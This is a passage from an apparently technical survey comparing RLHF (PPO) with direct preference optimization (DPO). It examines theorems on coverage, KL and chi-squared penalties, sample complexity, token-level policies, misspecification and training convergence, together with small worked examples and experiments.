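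For RLHF, Song and colleagues replace global coverage with coverage inside a KL ball, and they must first show that the trained policy lies in the ball. Lemma 4.1 does this by assuming that the learned reward always lies between $-R'$ and $R'$. From the formula for the optimal policy,

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{RLHF}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta},$$

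because neither $\hat r/\beta$ nor $-\log Z$ can exceed $R'/\beta$. The KL divergence is an average of these log ratios, so it is also at most $2R'/\beta$. Theorem 4.2 then repeats the three steps and bounds the shortfall of RLHF by order $C_{\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, with $\varepsilon_{\text{kl}} = 2R'/\beta$.

| Assumption | What it contributes | Method |
|---|---|---|
| The policy is exactly optimal for its learned or implicit reward | Removes the KL terms in step 1 | Both |
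| Global coverage | Replaces the policies with the reference policy in step 2 | DPO |
| Coverage inside a KL ball | Does the same for policies near the reference | RLHF |
| Learned rewards have a fixed limit | Places the trained policy inside the ball | RLHF |
| Rewards are accurate on the reference policy's responses | Gives the $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ in step 3 | Both |

### What the separation depends on

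None of these assumptions involves exploration. In Song and colleagues' proof, both methods learn about human preferences from the same fixed pairs, and RLHF does better only because its policy stays close to the reference. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) instead attributes the result to online methods' ability to explore high-reward responses missing from the dataset.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that their counterexample would defeat RLHF too if the learned reward for $y_3$ could grow without limit. They respond that developers routinely clip or normalize the rewards that PPO receives, but they see no natural way to restrict a class of policies so that DPO's implicit reward stays within fixed limits.

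This is a fair description of practice, but it changes what the theorems explain. Suppose a DPO policy had a matching limit, so that the implicit rewards of two responses to the same prompt never differed by more than $2R'$. Because the probabilities under each policy add up to 1, at least one response would be no more likely than under the reference policy, so its implicit reward would be zero or less. No response could then have an implicit reward above $2R'$, and the KL divergence would be at most $2R'/\beta$, exactly as in Lemma 4.1. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for DPO with an explicit limit on KL divergence, which motivates their hybrid method, HyPO. The theorems therefore distinguish between methods that limit how far the policy can move and methods that don't. PPO usually falls in the first group and DPO in the second, but DPO with such a limit would belong in the first.

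The size of the constant is a more serious problem, because a policy can have a modest KL divergence and still make one response far more likely than it was. Suppose a response has probability 0.5 under the trained policy and a log ratio of 40. It contributes $0.5 \times 40 = 20$ to the KL divergence, but its probability has grown by a factor of $e^{40}$, or about $2 \times 10^{17}$. A divergence of 20 is not extreme, since the policies in Song and colleagues' own summarization experiments ended between 27 and 69.

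The formula for the optimal policy gives a somewhat better limit, but it is still too large to help. If learned rewards range from 0 to 1 and $\beta = 0.05$, RLHF can make a response up to $e^{20}$ (about 485 million) times as likely. Offsetting a constant of that size would take more than $10^{17}$ times as many pairs. Song and colleagues recognize that the constant can grow exponentially, but they assume that it is reasonably small. Real policies may be far from the worst case, but then the theorem does not guarantee their good performance.

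### Missing information or the wrong penalty

Over-optimization occurs when a policy's learned reward keeps rising while its true quality falls. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2025) asks whether this happens because the preference pairs contain too little information or because the algorithms use that information badly. A better algorithm trained on the same pairs could avoid the problem only in the second case.

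They use a weaker coverage requirement that concerns only one policy at a time:

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

If a policy always gives a response that the reference policy gives 1% of the time, its $C^\pi$ is 100. Researchers who study learning from fixed datasets regard a guarantee based on $C^\pi$ as the best kind available, because it ensures that the trained policy does about as well as any policy the data cover well.

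A KL penalty doesn't provide this guarantee, as Huang and colleagues show with a four-response example. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs. The reference policy gives a safe response half the time, each of two rare responses once in 2,000 times, and a worthless response otherwise. The safe response has a reward of 0.5. One of the rare responses has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the developer doesn't know which is which. About one dataset in seven will contain neither rare response, and the fitted reward may then be highest for the wrong one. If it is, the optimal KL-penalized policy at $\beta = 0.05$ gives the rare response with a reward of 0 96% of the time, even though a policy that always gives the safe response would have been easy to learn.

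A larger $\beta$ reduces this error but keeps the policy too close to the reference. In a slightly larger version of the example, no choice of $\beta$ brings the error below the order of $1/\log n$. RLHF fails in the same way when it solves its objective exactly, because it then fits a reward and applies the formula for the optimal policy, which is how Huang and colleagues treat DPO.

Their remedy, chi-squared preference optimization, changes the DPO loss only by replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio $z = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with $z + \log z$. For a response that has become 1,000 times as likely, $\log z$ is only 6.9, while $z + \log z$ is about 1,007. The name comes from the chi-squared divergence, which equals $C^\pi$ up to a constant shift and scale, so the penalty directly measures how poorly the data cover the policy. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.05$, the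 new optimum makes a response at most about 21 times as likely, up to a constant factor, compared with 485 million times under DPO's KL penalty.

Huang and colleagues prove that, for any comparison policy $\pi'$ and a suitable $\beta$, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies, with high probability,

$$V_{r^*}(\pi') - V_{r^*}(\hat\pi) \lesssim B\, e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi'} \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

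Here $V_{r^*}$ is the average true reward, $R_{\max}$ is the range of that reward, $B$ limits the difference between the implicit rewards of two responses, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The theorem also requires the candidates to include the optimal policy for the new objective. The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ is about 7 for a reward range of 1 but about 22,000 for a range of 5, so this bound can also be too loose to predict a benchmark score.

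Even so, it weakens the claim that PPO performs better because online sampling is necessary. A method that never samples a response can avoid over-optimization and match the best policy that the data cover. Huang and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for a two-stage version that uses an explicit reward model, could be trained with PPO, and does not need the constant $B$. They say that clipping an explicit reward is natural, while limiting a policy's implicit rewards would require checking all pairs of response probabilities. This supports part of Song and colleagues' answer about clipping.

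Huang and colleagues tested the method by training a model with about 1 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using GPT-4o as the judge. At $\beta = 0.05$ and one pass through the data, the new method won 56.5% of comparisons with a baseline and DPO won 55.8%, a difference well within the noise. After four passes, the new method won 48.0% and DPO won 38.0%. At $\beta = 0.005$, after four passes, the new method won 51.6% and DPO won 0.5%. The preference pairs were the same in every run, so the collapse came from how DPO used them. The team searched over two extra settings for the new method, which may have given it some advantage.

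Better penalties cannot recover information that the pairs lack. In the four-response example, no method could reliably find the better rare response because neither rare response appeared in the data. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) similarly describes how training on a fixed dataset can compete with any policy that the dataset covers well.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in the worst case, any method that learns from pairs sampled from the reference policy needs on the order of $C/\epsilon^2$ pairs to reach an error of $\epsilon$, where $C$ is a coverage constant that can be exponentially large. Online DPO with fresh preference labels needs only about $C \ln(1/\epsilon)$, because each round moves the policy closer to the best one and so makes the next round's pairs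 more informative. At an error of 0.01, ignoring other constants, that is roughly $5C$ pairs instead of $10{,}000C$.

The gain depends on new labels. PPO gets them when test cases score its programs. If it instead relies on a reward model fitted to the original pairs, it gets no new labels, and the same lower bound applies to it as to DPO. Kim and colleagues therefore offer a better explanation of PPO's leads over standard DPO on code than of its leads on chat benchmarks where both methods learned from the same human comparisons. Their theorems also assume that the policy class contains the best policy and that the labels follow the true preferences.

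### Reasons to doubt that coverage is the whole explanation

DPO can fail even when coverage is good. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* gives an example with three responses whose rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy gives each response a third of the time, so the global coverage constant is only 3. The trained policy has a single parameter, and raising the probability of the first response necessarily lowers that of the second, the best one. If nearly all the pairs compare the first response with the third, DPO raises the first one's probability. At $\beta = 2$ the average reward falls from 1.00 to about 0.88, even with unlimited pairs and perfect optimization. This doesn't contradict Song and colleagues' Theorem 4.1, because the policy cannot represent the true reward and so $\varepsilon$ is not small, but it shows that DPO can fall behind for a reason that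 better coverage would not remove.

A response that is absent from the pairs may be easy to judge if it resembles responses in them. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses described by 16 shared features and compared only the first 50. The best response was not among those 50, but both DPO and online reinforcement learning raised its probability. When the researchers removed the shared features, so that learning about one response revealed nothing about another, DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses whether they were good or bad. Measuring coverage by exact responses, as the definitions above do, can therefore make a dataset look much worse than it is.

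Swamy and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote *The Importance of Online Data*, say coverage contributes to the gap but does not explain all of it. They note that adding to DPO a KL penalty on sampled responses narrows the gap without closing it. SimPO, which learns from fixed pairs with no explicit penalty for leaving the reference policy, does well on several benchmarks. Online methods also do better on some tasks where staying near the reference policy has little value. Finally, their own online and offline DPO runs used the same form of penalty and still performed differently. The SimPO result is the weakest of these points, since a small learning rate or a short training run can keep a method close to its starting point without an explicit penalty.

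### What the view predicts

If poor coverage causes PPO's lead, the lead should grow as the responses in the preference pairs become less like those the trained policy produces. DPO models that perform worse than PPO models should have moved further from the reference policy and should put more probability on responses unlike any in the data. Adding a KL penalty on sampled responses to DPO should close much of the gap without new labels.

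Four times as many pairs from the same source should only halve the part of the shortfall that the bound describes. A smaller number of pairs that include the missing responses could help much more. New labels on the current policy's responses should help most, and they should help both DPO and PPO.

The theory also makes predictions about settings other than the data. Lowering $\beta$ should make both methods more vulnerable to reward errors, especially DPO if nothing limits its implicit rewards. PPO should lose much of its protection if developers stop clipping or normalizing its rewards. When the pairs cover the best responses and the KL penalty is strong, PPO and DPO should perform about equally, and any remaining lead must have another cause.

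## The view that a reward is easier to estimate than a policy

Even if the preference pairs cover every response that matters, RLHF might still make better use of them than DPO. Human labels are scarce, and a fixed number of them may be enough to estimate the reward more accurately than the policy, because the reward is the simpler function. RLHF uses the labels only to learn the reward. It then turns the reward into a policy through reinforcement learning, a harder step that needs computation but no further labels. DPO has to learn the whole policy from the labels.

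This argument starts at a disadvantage, because in the simplest model that theorists use, the two methods return exactly the same policy.

### When both methods give the same answer

Fix a prompt and describe each response $y$ by a vector of features $\psi(y)$. Suppose that the reward is linear in these features and that the policy reweights the reference policy by the exponential of a linear function of them, which makes it a log-linear policy:

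$$r_\theta(y) = \beta\,\theta^\top\psi(y), \qquad \pi_\theta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\theta^\top\psi(y)}}{Z_\theta}.$$

The implicit reward that DPO fits then gives the same difference between two responses as the explicit reward:

$$\begin{aligned}
\hat r_{\pi_\theta}(y_w) - \hat r_{\pi_\theta}(y_l) &= \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} \\
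&= \big(\beta\,\theta^\top\psi(y_w) - \beta\log Z_\theta\big) - \big(\beta\,\theta^\top\psi(y_l) - \beta\log Z_\theta\big) \\
&= r_\theta(y_w) - r_\theta(y_l).
\end{aligned}$$

The two losses are therefore the same function of $\theta$, so the same $\hat\theta$ minimizes both. RLHF still has to find the optimal policy for the reward $r_{\hat\theta}$, but the formula for the optimal policy shows that this is $\pi_{\hat\theta}$, which DPO has already found. This holds for any number of pairs, any amount of noise, and any choice of responses to compare. Shi and colleagues note that the two methods have the same sample complexity in this model.

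Swamy and colleagues prove a more general version that needs no linear features. They take any class of policies and let the reward class consist of the log-probabilities that those policies give to whole responses. They leave out the reference policy at first, so the KL penalty becomes a bonus for entropy, $H(\pi)$. Suppose the reward that best fits the pairs is $\log\hat\pi$. The reinforcement learning stage then maximizes

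$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\hat\pi(y)\big] + H(\pi) = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi),$$

which reaches its maximum of zero at $\pi = \hat\pi$. Reinforcement learning hands back the policy that direct fitting would have produced. A second theorem restores the reference policy and shows that RLHF and DPO agree, provided that the best policies among all conceivable ones lie in the class.

These equivalences hold even when coverage is poor. They don't contradict the theorems that give RLHF a weaker coverage requirement than DPO, because those theorems limit the size of RLHF's learned reward but not of DPO's implicit reward, and so compare two different classes of functions.

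It is reasonable, as a first approximation, to assume that the reward and policy classes match, because developers often build the reward model from the same architecture as the policy, and sometimes from the same checkpoint. Attributing PPO's lead to easier estimation therefore requires identifying how a reward and a policy differ even when their classes match.

### Fewer parameters to estimate

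Nika and colleagues start from the number of parameters. Their reward is linear in $d_R$ features and lies between 0 and 1, and their policy is log-linear in $d_P$ features. Leaving out logarithms and some constants, their main bounds on the suboptimality gap are

$$G(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}) \approx \Lambda_R\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} + D, \qquad G(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) \approx \Lambda_P\,\frac{d_P}{\beta n} + D.$$

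The coverage numbers $\Lambda_R$ and $\Lambda_P$ are large when the pairs barely vary in some direction of the feature space. The term $D$ is the reward lost to the KL penalty, and it is at most $\beta$ times the divergence between the truly optimal policy and the reference policy.

In the RLHF bound, a smaller temperature $\beta$ reduces $D$ and does not change the other term, so Nika and colleagues say that RLHF can effectively set $\beta = 0$. This is safe in the theorem because $\Lambda_R$ measures coverage in every feature direction, so a poorly covered direction has already made the bound large. There is no such safeguard with a real reward model. In the DPO bound, a small $\beta$ inflates the first term. The best compromise is $\beta$ of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which makes the bound the same order. The two bounds then differ mainly in dimension. If the policy has ten times as many parameters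 as the reward, DPO needs about ten times as many pairs to reach the same bound.

If $\beta$ is fixed and both dimensions equal $d$, the main terms cross at $n = d/\beta^2$, ignoring the coverage numbers. With 1,000 parameters and $\beta = 0.1$, RLHF's main term is smaller below 100,000 pairs, and DPO's is smaller above that. Nika and colleagues similarly expect RLHF to do better when $n$ is smaller than $d$, which they say is usually the case for large language models, and DPO to do better when $n$ is much larger.

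Neither half of that conclusion is well supported. When $n$ is smaller than $d$, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is greater than 1. Rewards in this model lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can have a gap that large. Both bounds then hold for every policy, so comparing them doesn't rank the methods.

This view also conflicts with the equivalence above. Nika and colleagues assume that the policy features can express every reward that the reward features can. If the two sets also have the same dimension, and neither contains redundant features, they express the same functions. RLHF and DPO then solve the same regression and return the same policy, as long as neither reaches a limit on the size of its parameters. In that case, the two formulas are bounds on the same policy, so they can't describe a performance gap.

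The different rates come from the proofs. Shi and colleagues use the fact that a policy's shortfall on the KL-penalized objective is exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. For small errors, a KL divergence grows with the square of the error in the log-probabilities. An error of $\sqrt{d/n}$ in the reward becomes an error of $\sqrt{d/n}/\beta$ in the log-probabilities. Squaring that and multiplying by $\beta$ gives $d/(\beta n)$, the DPO rate. The RLHF proof bounds the shortfall by the reward error directly, which gives $\sqrt{d/n}$. The DPO bound is tighter when there are many pairs, and the RLHF bound is tighter when there are few.

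A difference remains when the reward needs fewer parameters than the policy. Suppose 100 features determine the reward and the policy has 1,000. A reward model that uses only those 100 has less to estimate, while DPO has to learn from the labels that the other 900 features don't affect the reward. But this advantage requires choosing a small reward class that contains the true reward. Support for smaller reward models in practice is mixed. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's large policy with a much smaller reward model, but *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports better results with a larger reward model.

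Nika and colleagues also bound the error remaining after gradient descent. Each step multiplies this bound by $1 - 1/n$ for the reward model and $1 - \beta/n$ for DPO. At $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO bound takes about ten times as many steps to shrink by the same proportion.

Nika and colleagues then let the true reward lie outside the linear class, within $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ of the best linear fit. The RLHF bound grows by $2\epsilon_{\text{app}}$, and more pairs do not remove this term. The DPO bound grows by the smaller of $2\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ and a term proportional to $\beta$ times the divergence between the best log-linear policy and the optimal one. They conclude that lowering $\beta$ as $n$ grows can make the divergence term vanish, provided the divergence stays bounded. That condition may fail because the optimal policy's log-probabilities contain $r^*/\beta$. A fixed error in the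 reward therefore becomes a larger error in the log-probabilities as $\beta$ falls, and the divergence can grow as fast as $\beta$ shrinks.

The analysis so far treats a whole response as a single choice, and Nika and colleagues expect the reward and policy dimensions to be similar in that setting. They expect a larger difference when a policy acts in steps, as a language model does when it chooses one token at a time. The policy may then need many parameters to represent the long-run consequences of each step, even if the reward is simple.

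### What a token-by-token policy has to learn

A reward model reads a finished response and outputs one number. A policy has to decide on the first token before the rest exists, so it needs to know how well responses that begin with that token tend to turn out. Shi and colleagues write the optimal policy for each token $y_t$ as

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})\, e^{q^*(y_{\le t})/\beta},$$

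where $y_{<t}$ stands for the earlier tokens and $y_{\le t}$ includes the new one. At the last token, $q^*$ equals the reward. At any earlier token,

$$q^*(y_{\le t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\, e^{q^*(y_{\le t},\,s)/\beta},$$

an average over the next token $s$ that gives extra weight to good continuations. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a soft value function.

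In a two-token example with $\beta = 1$, a response that starts with A earns 2 or 0 depending on its second token, and a response that starts with B always earns 1. If the reference policy starts with A and B equally often and gives A's two endings equal probability, $q^*$ is 1.43 for A and 1 for B, and the best policy starts with A 61% of the time. If the reference policy instead produces A's good ending only 10% of the time, $q^*$ for A falls to 0.49 and the best policy starts with A only 38% of the time. The reward is the same in both cases, so a reward model would have nothing new to learn, but the DPO policy has to learn a function that depends on both the reward and the reference policy.

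Shi and colleagues build a task in which this mixing costs DPO data. A response is a pair of tokens $(a,b)$, and its reward is

$$r^*(a,b) = \beta\,\big(s^\top\psi(a) + \psi_1(a,b)\big).$$

Only $k$ of the $d$ entries of the vector $s$ are nonzero, so few features of the first token matter directly. By design, the first feature of the whole response, $\psi_1(a,b)$, equals a feature of $b$ plus $u^\top\psi(a)$, where most entries of the vector $u$ are nonzero.

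The reward model gets $u^\top\psi(a)$ directly from its features, so it has to estimate only the sparse vector $s$. The policy can't do this, because $u^\top\psi(a)$ is the same for every candidate $b$ and cancels out when the policy chooses among them. The term has to affect the choice of $a$ instead, so the policy's weights for the first token must equal $s + u$, which is not sparse. The theorem assumes that both methods have the correct weights for the second token, so it compares them only on the first.

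The table gives the order of the average squared error in the reward differences between paired responses.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Reward model, searching over all sets of $k$ features | $k\log d/n$ |
| Reward model, with a penalty that favors sparse weights | $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ |
| DPO, maximum likelihood | $d/n$ |
| DPO, any estimator, once $n$ exceeds roughly $d^2$ | At least $d/n$ |

The size of the advantage depends on how sparse real rewards are. Shi and colleagues cite measurements by Yao, He and Gastpar, who found that a reward model with frozen features worked well with 4.2% to 7.5% of its weights nonzero. With 1,000 features, and ignoring constants, $k\log d$ is between 290 and 520, so DPO's squared error is about 2 to 3.5 times the reward model's.

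Even that advantage requires a search over all sets of $k$ features, which is impractical when $d$ is large. The sparsity penalty is practical, but its guarantee is weaker than DPO's in the range where the lower bound for DPO applies. Ordinary maximum likelihood, the usual way to train reward models, makes no explicit use of sparsity and would also have an error of order $d/n$.

Shi and colleagues also compare the resulting policies. RLHF with the exhaustive search falls short by at most order $\sqrt{kd\log d/n}$, and DPO by at least order $d^2/n$ once $n$ exceeds about $d^2\log d$. Leaving out constants, DPO's lower bound can exceed RLHF's upper bound only if the share of nonzero weights is below about $1/(\log d)^2$. For 1,000 features that is 2%, less than the measured 4.2% to 7.5%. The theorem therefore proves that a gap can exist, but it doesn't prove one at the sparsity reported for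 a real reward model. The proof also covers only two-token responses, although Shi and colleagues expect the same effect in longer ones.

### Verifying and generating

Swamy and colleagues make a similar argument that doesn't rely on linear features, which is that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. A program that judges routes through a maze only has to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a program that finds routes has to know the right direction at every point. If preferences are like this, a modest number of pairs might be enough to learn to judge answers but not to produce them.

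Their equivalence theorem poses a problem for this view. If the reward and policy networks can represent the same functions, counting the candidate functions implies that both networks need the same amount of data. Swamy and colleagues respond that this count is the wrong measure, because trained neural networks tend to find simple functions without needing more samples as the networks grow. Training would then select a simple reward from those the network can represent, and reinforcement learning would turn it into a policy that is optimal for that reward, even if the policy itself is complicated.

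They prove a version of this. Let $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$ be any set of simple rewards, and call a policy restricted if it is optimal for some reward in that set. RLHF returns the same policy as maximum likelihood over only the restricted policies, provided that the policy network can represent the optimum for the fitted reward and that the best restricted policy corresponds to a reward in the set. DPO searches over all policies. A preference for simple functions doesn't help DPO in the same way, because a language model's next-token scores correspond to $q^*$, which can be complicated even when the reward is simple.

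The theorem holds for any set called simple, so the explanation depends on a claim about neural network training that nobody has made precise. Swamy and colleagues offer indirect support. On Reddit summaries, a reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries doesn't take a large network. They also report that the advantage of online training nearly disappeared on tasks where judging an output should be as hard as producing one.

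More direct evidence comes from measuring how well each kind of reward predicts human choices. Swamy and colleagues trained three scorers on the same summary comparisons, starting from the same checkpoint:

- an explicit reward model, which reads the whole summary and outputs one number;
- a scorer that adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens and ignores the reference policy;
- the usual DPO implicit reward, which subtracts the reference policy's log-probabilities.

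On new pairs from the same source, the explicit model predicted the labels best and the DPO reward worst, averaged over three training runs. When each scorer picked the best of $N$ sampled summaries, increasing $N$ brought the win rates into the same order. Scoring token by token and subtracting the reference each reduced accuracy somewhat. Previous comparisons had changed both at once.

Lin, Seto and others found in 2024 that DPO's implicit reward generalizes less well to data unlike its training pairs than an explicit reward model does. Shi and colleagues point to similar results from Razin and others with Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In work on why language models make poor implicit reward models, Razin and others attribute the weakness to reliance on cues from individual tokens.

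The form of the implicit reward makes this plausible. It is a sum of one term per token, so training on a pair of answers directly raises or lowers the probability of the words in them. If people prefer an answer that begins "Certainly", DPO can fit the label by favoring that word. An explicit reward model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole answer, and differently worded answers can have similar representations.

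Reliance on token cues would make DPO's reward worse whenever wording changes between training and use, even on tasks where producing a good answer is easy. If Swamy and colleagues are right, the advantage should instead depend on how much harder it is to produce a good answer than to judge one. The accuracy results on summaries fit both explanations.

### When a model cannot represent the answer

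Collecting more preference pairs does not remove misspecification, so Shi and colleagues compare the methods with unlimited pairs and perfect optimization. Any difference between the methods then depends only on the capacity of the reward model and the policy.

| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy can represent the optimum | Performance on the KL-penalized objective |
|---|---|---|
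| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO are equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good as DPO and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good as RLHF and sometimes better |
| No | No, and both have the same limits | RLHF equals standard DPO; online DPO can beat both |
| No | No, and their limits differ | Either method can win |

An example with three responses shows how DPO can underperform when the policy is limited. Responses 1 and 2 both have reward 1, response 3 has reward 0, and the reference policy is uniform. The policy has one adjustable number $x$. Raising $x$ makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely, and lowering it does the opposite, because the features of response 3 lie halfway between those of the other two.

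DPO has to fit all the comparisons at once. Responses 1 and 2 each beat response 3 about 73% of the time, but the first comparison pulls $x$ up and the second pulls it down. The two cancel, so DPO leaves the policy uniform, with an average reward of 0.67. RLHF's reward model scores responses 1 and 2 equally, so the policy can make one of them unlikely without losing reward. If the KL penalty is weak enough to allow $x = 10$, the useless response appears less than 1% of the time and the average reward exceeds 0.99.

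DPO can still fail when it collects fresh pairs. In a similar problem with a limit on $x$, Shi and colleagues show that online DPO also ends at the uniform policy, even with a sampling scheme that other theorists designed to make it follow the RLHF objective.

Putting the same limitation on the reward model reverses the result. A linear reward model with these features has to score response 3 halfway between the other two, and the best fit gives all three the same score. With equal scores, RLHF returns the reference policy, while DPO with an unrestricted policy finds the optimum.

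Shi and colleagues tested these cases on GPT-2-large (774 million parameters). They took prompts from a safety dataset and used a separate harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. They compared RLHF with online DPO, running each condition three times.

RLHF did better than online DPO when Shi and colleagues used the true reward and a weakened policy, but worse when they used a weakened reward model and a full policy. RLHF also did worse when they weakened both, which they attribute to a reward model that was too weak. In a separate test with neither weakened, RLHF's advantage grew as they increased the reward multiplier from 0.4 to 1 to 4. The theory predicts this, because online DPO's loss approximates the RLHF objective less well when rewards are large.

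These results agree with the signs in the table. But the strong reward model was the true reward, so RLHF had perfect information in that condition. Freezing half the layers was also a severe, artificial handicap. The experiments do not show how limited a normally trained policy or reward model is. They also leave out standard DPO, the version behind most of the benchmark gaps.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* describes what DPO does when its policy can't express the true reward. With unlimited pairs, DPO chooses the implicit reward that minimizes

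$$\sum_{x,\,y,\,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; \mathrm{KL}\Big(P_{r^*}(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\Big\|\,P_{r}(y \succ y' \mid x)\Big),$$

where $P_r$ is the preference probability under the Bradley–Terry model with reward $r$, and $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of times the dataset compares $y$ with $y'$. If the policy can express the true reward, the sum can reach zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise DPO has to compromise, and the counts decide where it compromises. Someone who collects more comparisons of one kind changes the policy that DPO converges to, even if every label follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

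The paper's example with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, where one parameter trades the first response against the second, shows how much this can matter. The table gives results for other mixes of pairs, again at $\beta = 2$ with unlimited labels.

| Training | Average reward | After subtracting the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs compare responses 1 and 3 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
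| DPO, nearly all pairs compare responses 1 and 2 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs compare responses 2 and 3 | 1.42 | 0.89 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 1.13 | 1.06 |

DPO can end up below its starting point, close to the best achievable value, or with a high reward but an excessive KL penalty. RLHF with the true reward can't reduce the average reward. It can always keep the reference policy, which has no KL penalty, so any other policy it chooses must earn at least as much reward. This guarantee doesn't hold when the reward model is flawed.

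The paper's remedy, AuxDPO, adds extra variables to the DPO loss. These absorb the part of the true reward that the policy can't express and that doesn't affect the RLHF solution. In the three-response example, adding the same amount to the rewards of responses 1 and 2 has no effect on the first step of RLHF training, because the policy can only raise one of them by lowering the other. The extra variables can absorb 1.5 from each, which leaves rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0. The policy can express these rewards, and training on them moves it toward the best response whichever pairs are most common in the data.

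The analysis is accurate when $\beta$ is large enough to keep the policy near the reference, but developers often use a $\beta$ of 0.1 or less. In experiments on language models, AuxDPO still agreed with held-out human preferences more often than DPO did. This suggests that misspecification hurts DPO in practice. Because AuxDPO and DPO are both direct methods, the comparison does not measure how much of PPO's lead misspecification explains.

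### Which gaps more data would close

Estimation error shrinks with more pairs and misspecification does not, so the explanations make different predictions.

| What differs | Which method it favors | Effect of more pairs of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| The reward has fewer parameters than the policy | RLHF | The advantage shrinks |
| The reward is sparse and the policy's target is not | RLHF, if reward training exploits sparsity | The advantage shrinks |
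| Judging is simpler than producing | RLHF | The advantage vanishes in the limit |
| The implicit reward relies on token cues | RLHF | Likely to shrink on similar text; may remain on unfamiliar wording |
| The policy cannot represent the optimum | RLHF | The advantage remains |
| The reward model cannot represent the true reward | DPO | The advantage remains |

The division is less clean in practice. Shi and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on few pairs behaves like one with limited capacity, since both give wrong scores. As a general rule, they say, RLHF returns the best available policy for its learned reward and DPO returns the best for its implicit reward, so the comparison depends on which reward is more accurate.

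Even varying the number of pairs may not settle the matter. Swamy and colleagues found a roughly constant gap between online and offline DPO as the number of pairs changed, which looks like misspecification. They suggest that more data may let the reward model learn a more complicated reward, whose optimal policy is even more complicated. In that case the gap would close only with far more pairs than any existing dataset contains. Their hypothesis is therefore consistent with both a shrinking gap and a constant one over any realistic range of $n$. A sharper test is to hold the number of pairs fixed and vary how much harder it is to produce a good answer than to judge one.

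## The view that training procedure, not statistics, makes the gap

The explanations based on coverage and estimation assume that training succeeds. Most of their theorems describe the exact minimizer of a loss, but the benchmarks compare neural networks trained for a few passes over the data, with settings found by trial and error. If the gap comes from what happens during training, PPO and DPO could score differently even with unlimited, perfectly labeled pairs.

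This view is strongest for DPO, because DPO's loss has many minimizers, including some that favor responses outside the data. Which one training approaches depends on the starting model, the learning rate, the length of training and the responses in the pairs, so a theorem about minimizers is not enough to determine it. PPO's objective has a single optimum once the reward is fixed, but PPO estimates its gradient from sampled responses and may never get close to that optimum.

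### What the convergence theorems assume

Nika and colleagues prove that the remaining error shrinks exponentially with the number of training steps. For both the reward model and DPO, each step uses the gradient over all the pairs, then moves the weights back inside a ball of fixed radius if they have left it. With linear features, both losses are logistic regressions, which satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. This means that wherever the loss is above its minimum, the gradient is large enough to keep reducing it steadily. The proof does not apply to transformers, whose loss may have flat regions and poor local minima.

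For the policy stage of RLHF, they analyze the update

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\big(\Psi_n\Psi_n^\top\big)^{\dagger}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{V}(\pi_{\theta_t}).$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the KL-penalized objective with the learned reward, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. The matrix $\Psi_n$ has one column of features for every possible response to every prompt in the data. After $t$ steps, the gap between the policy and the optimum is at most of order $e^{-(t-1)}/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.05$, ignoring constants, ten steps would bring the gap below 0.0025.

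The theorem's gradient is an exact average over all possible responses, while PPO estimates a gradient from a batch of samples, using a value model that is still being trained. A PPO step can therefore make the policy worse.

The proof also requires the columns of $\Psi_n$ to be linearly independent, which takes at least one parameter for every combination of prompt and response. With 1,000 prompts and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 50 million parameters for one-token answers and 2.5 trillion for two-token answers. Nika and colleagues consider the assumption mild because one can always construct features that satisfy it. But if DPO uses the same features and every pair has its own prompt, $d_P$ is at least $n$ times the number of possible responses. DPO's main statistical term, $d_P/(\beta n)$, is then far above the largest possible gap, which is 1.

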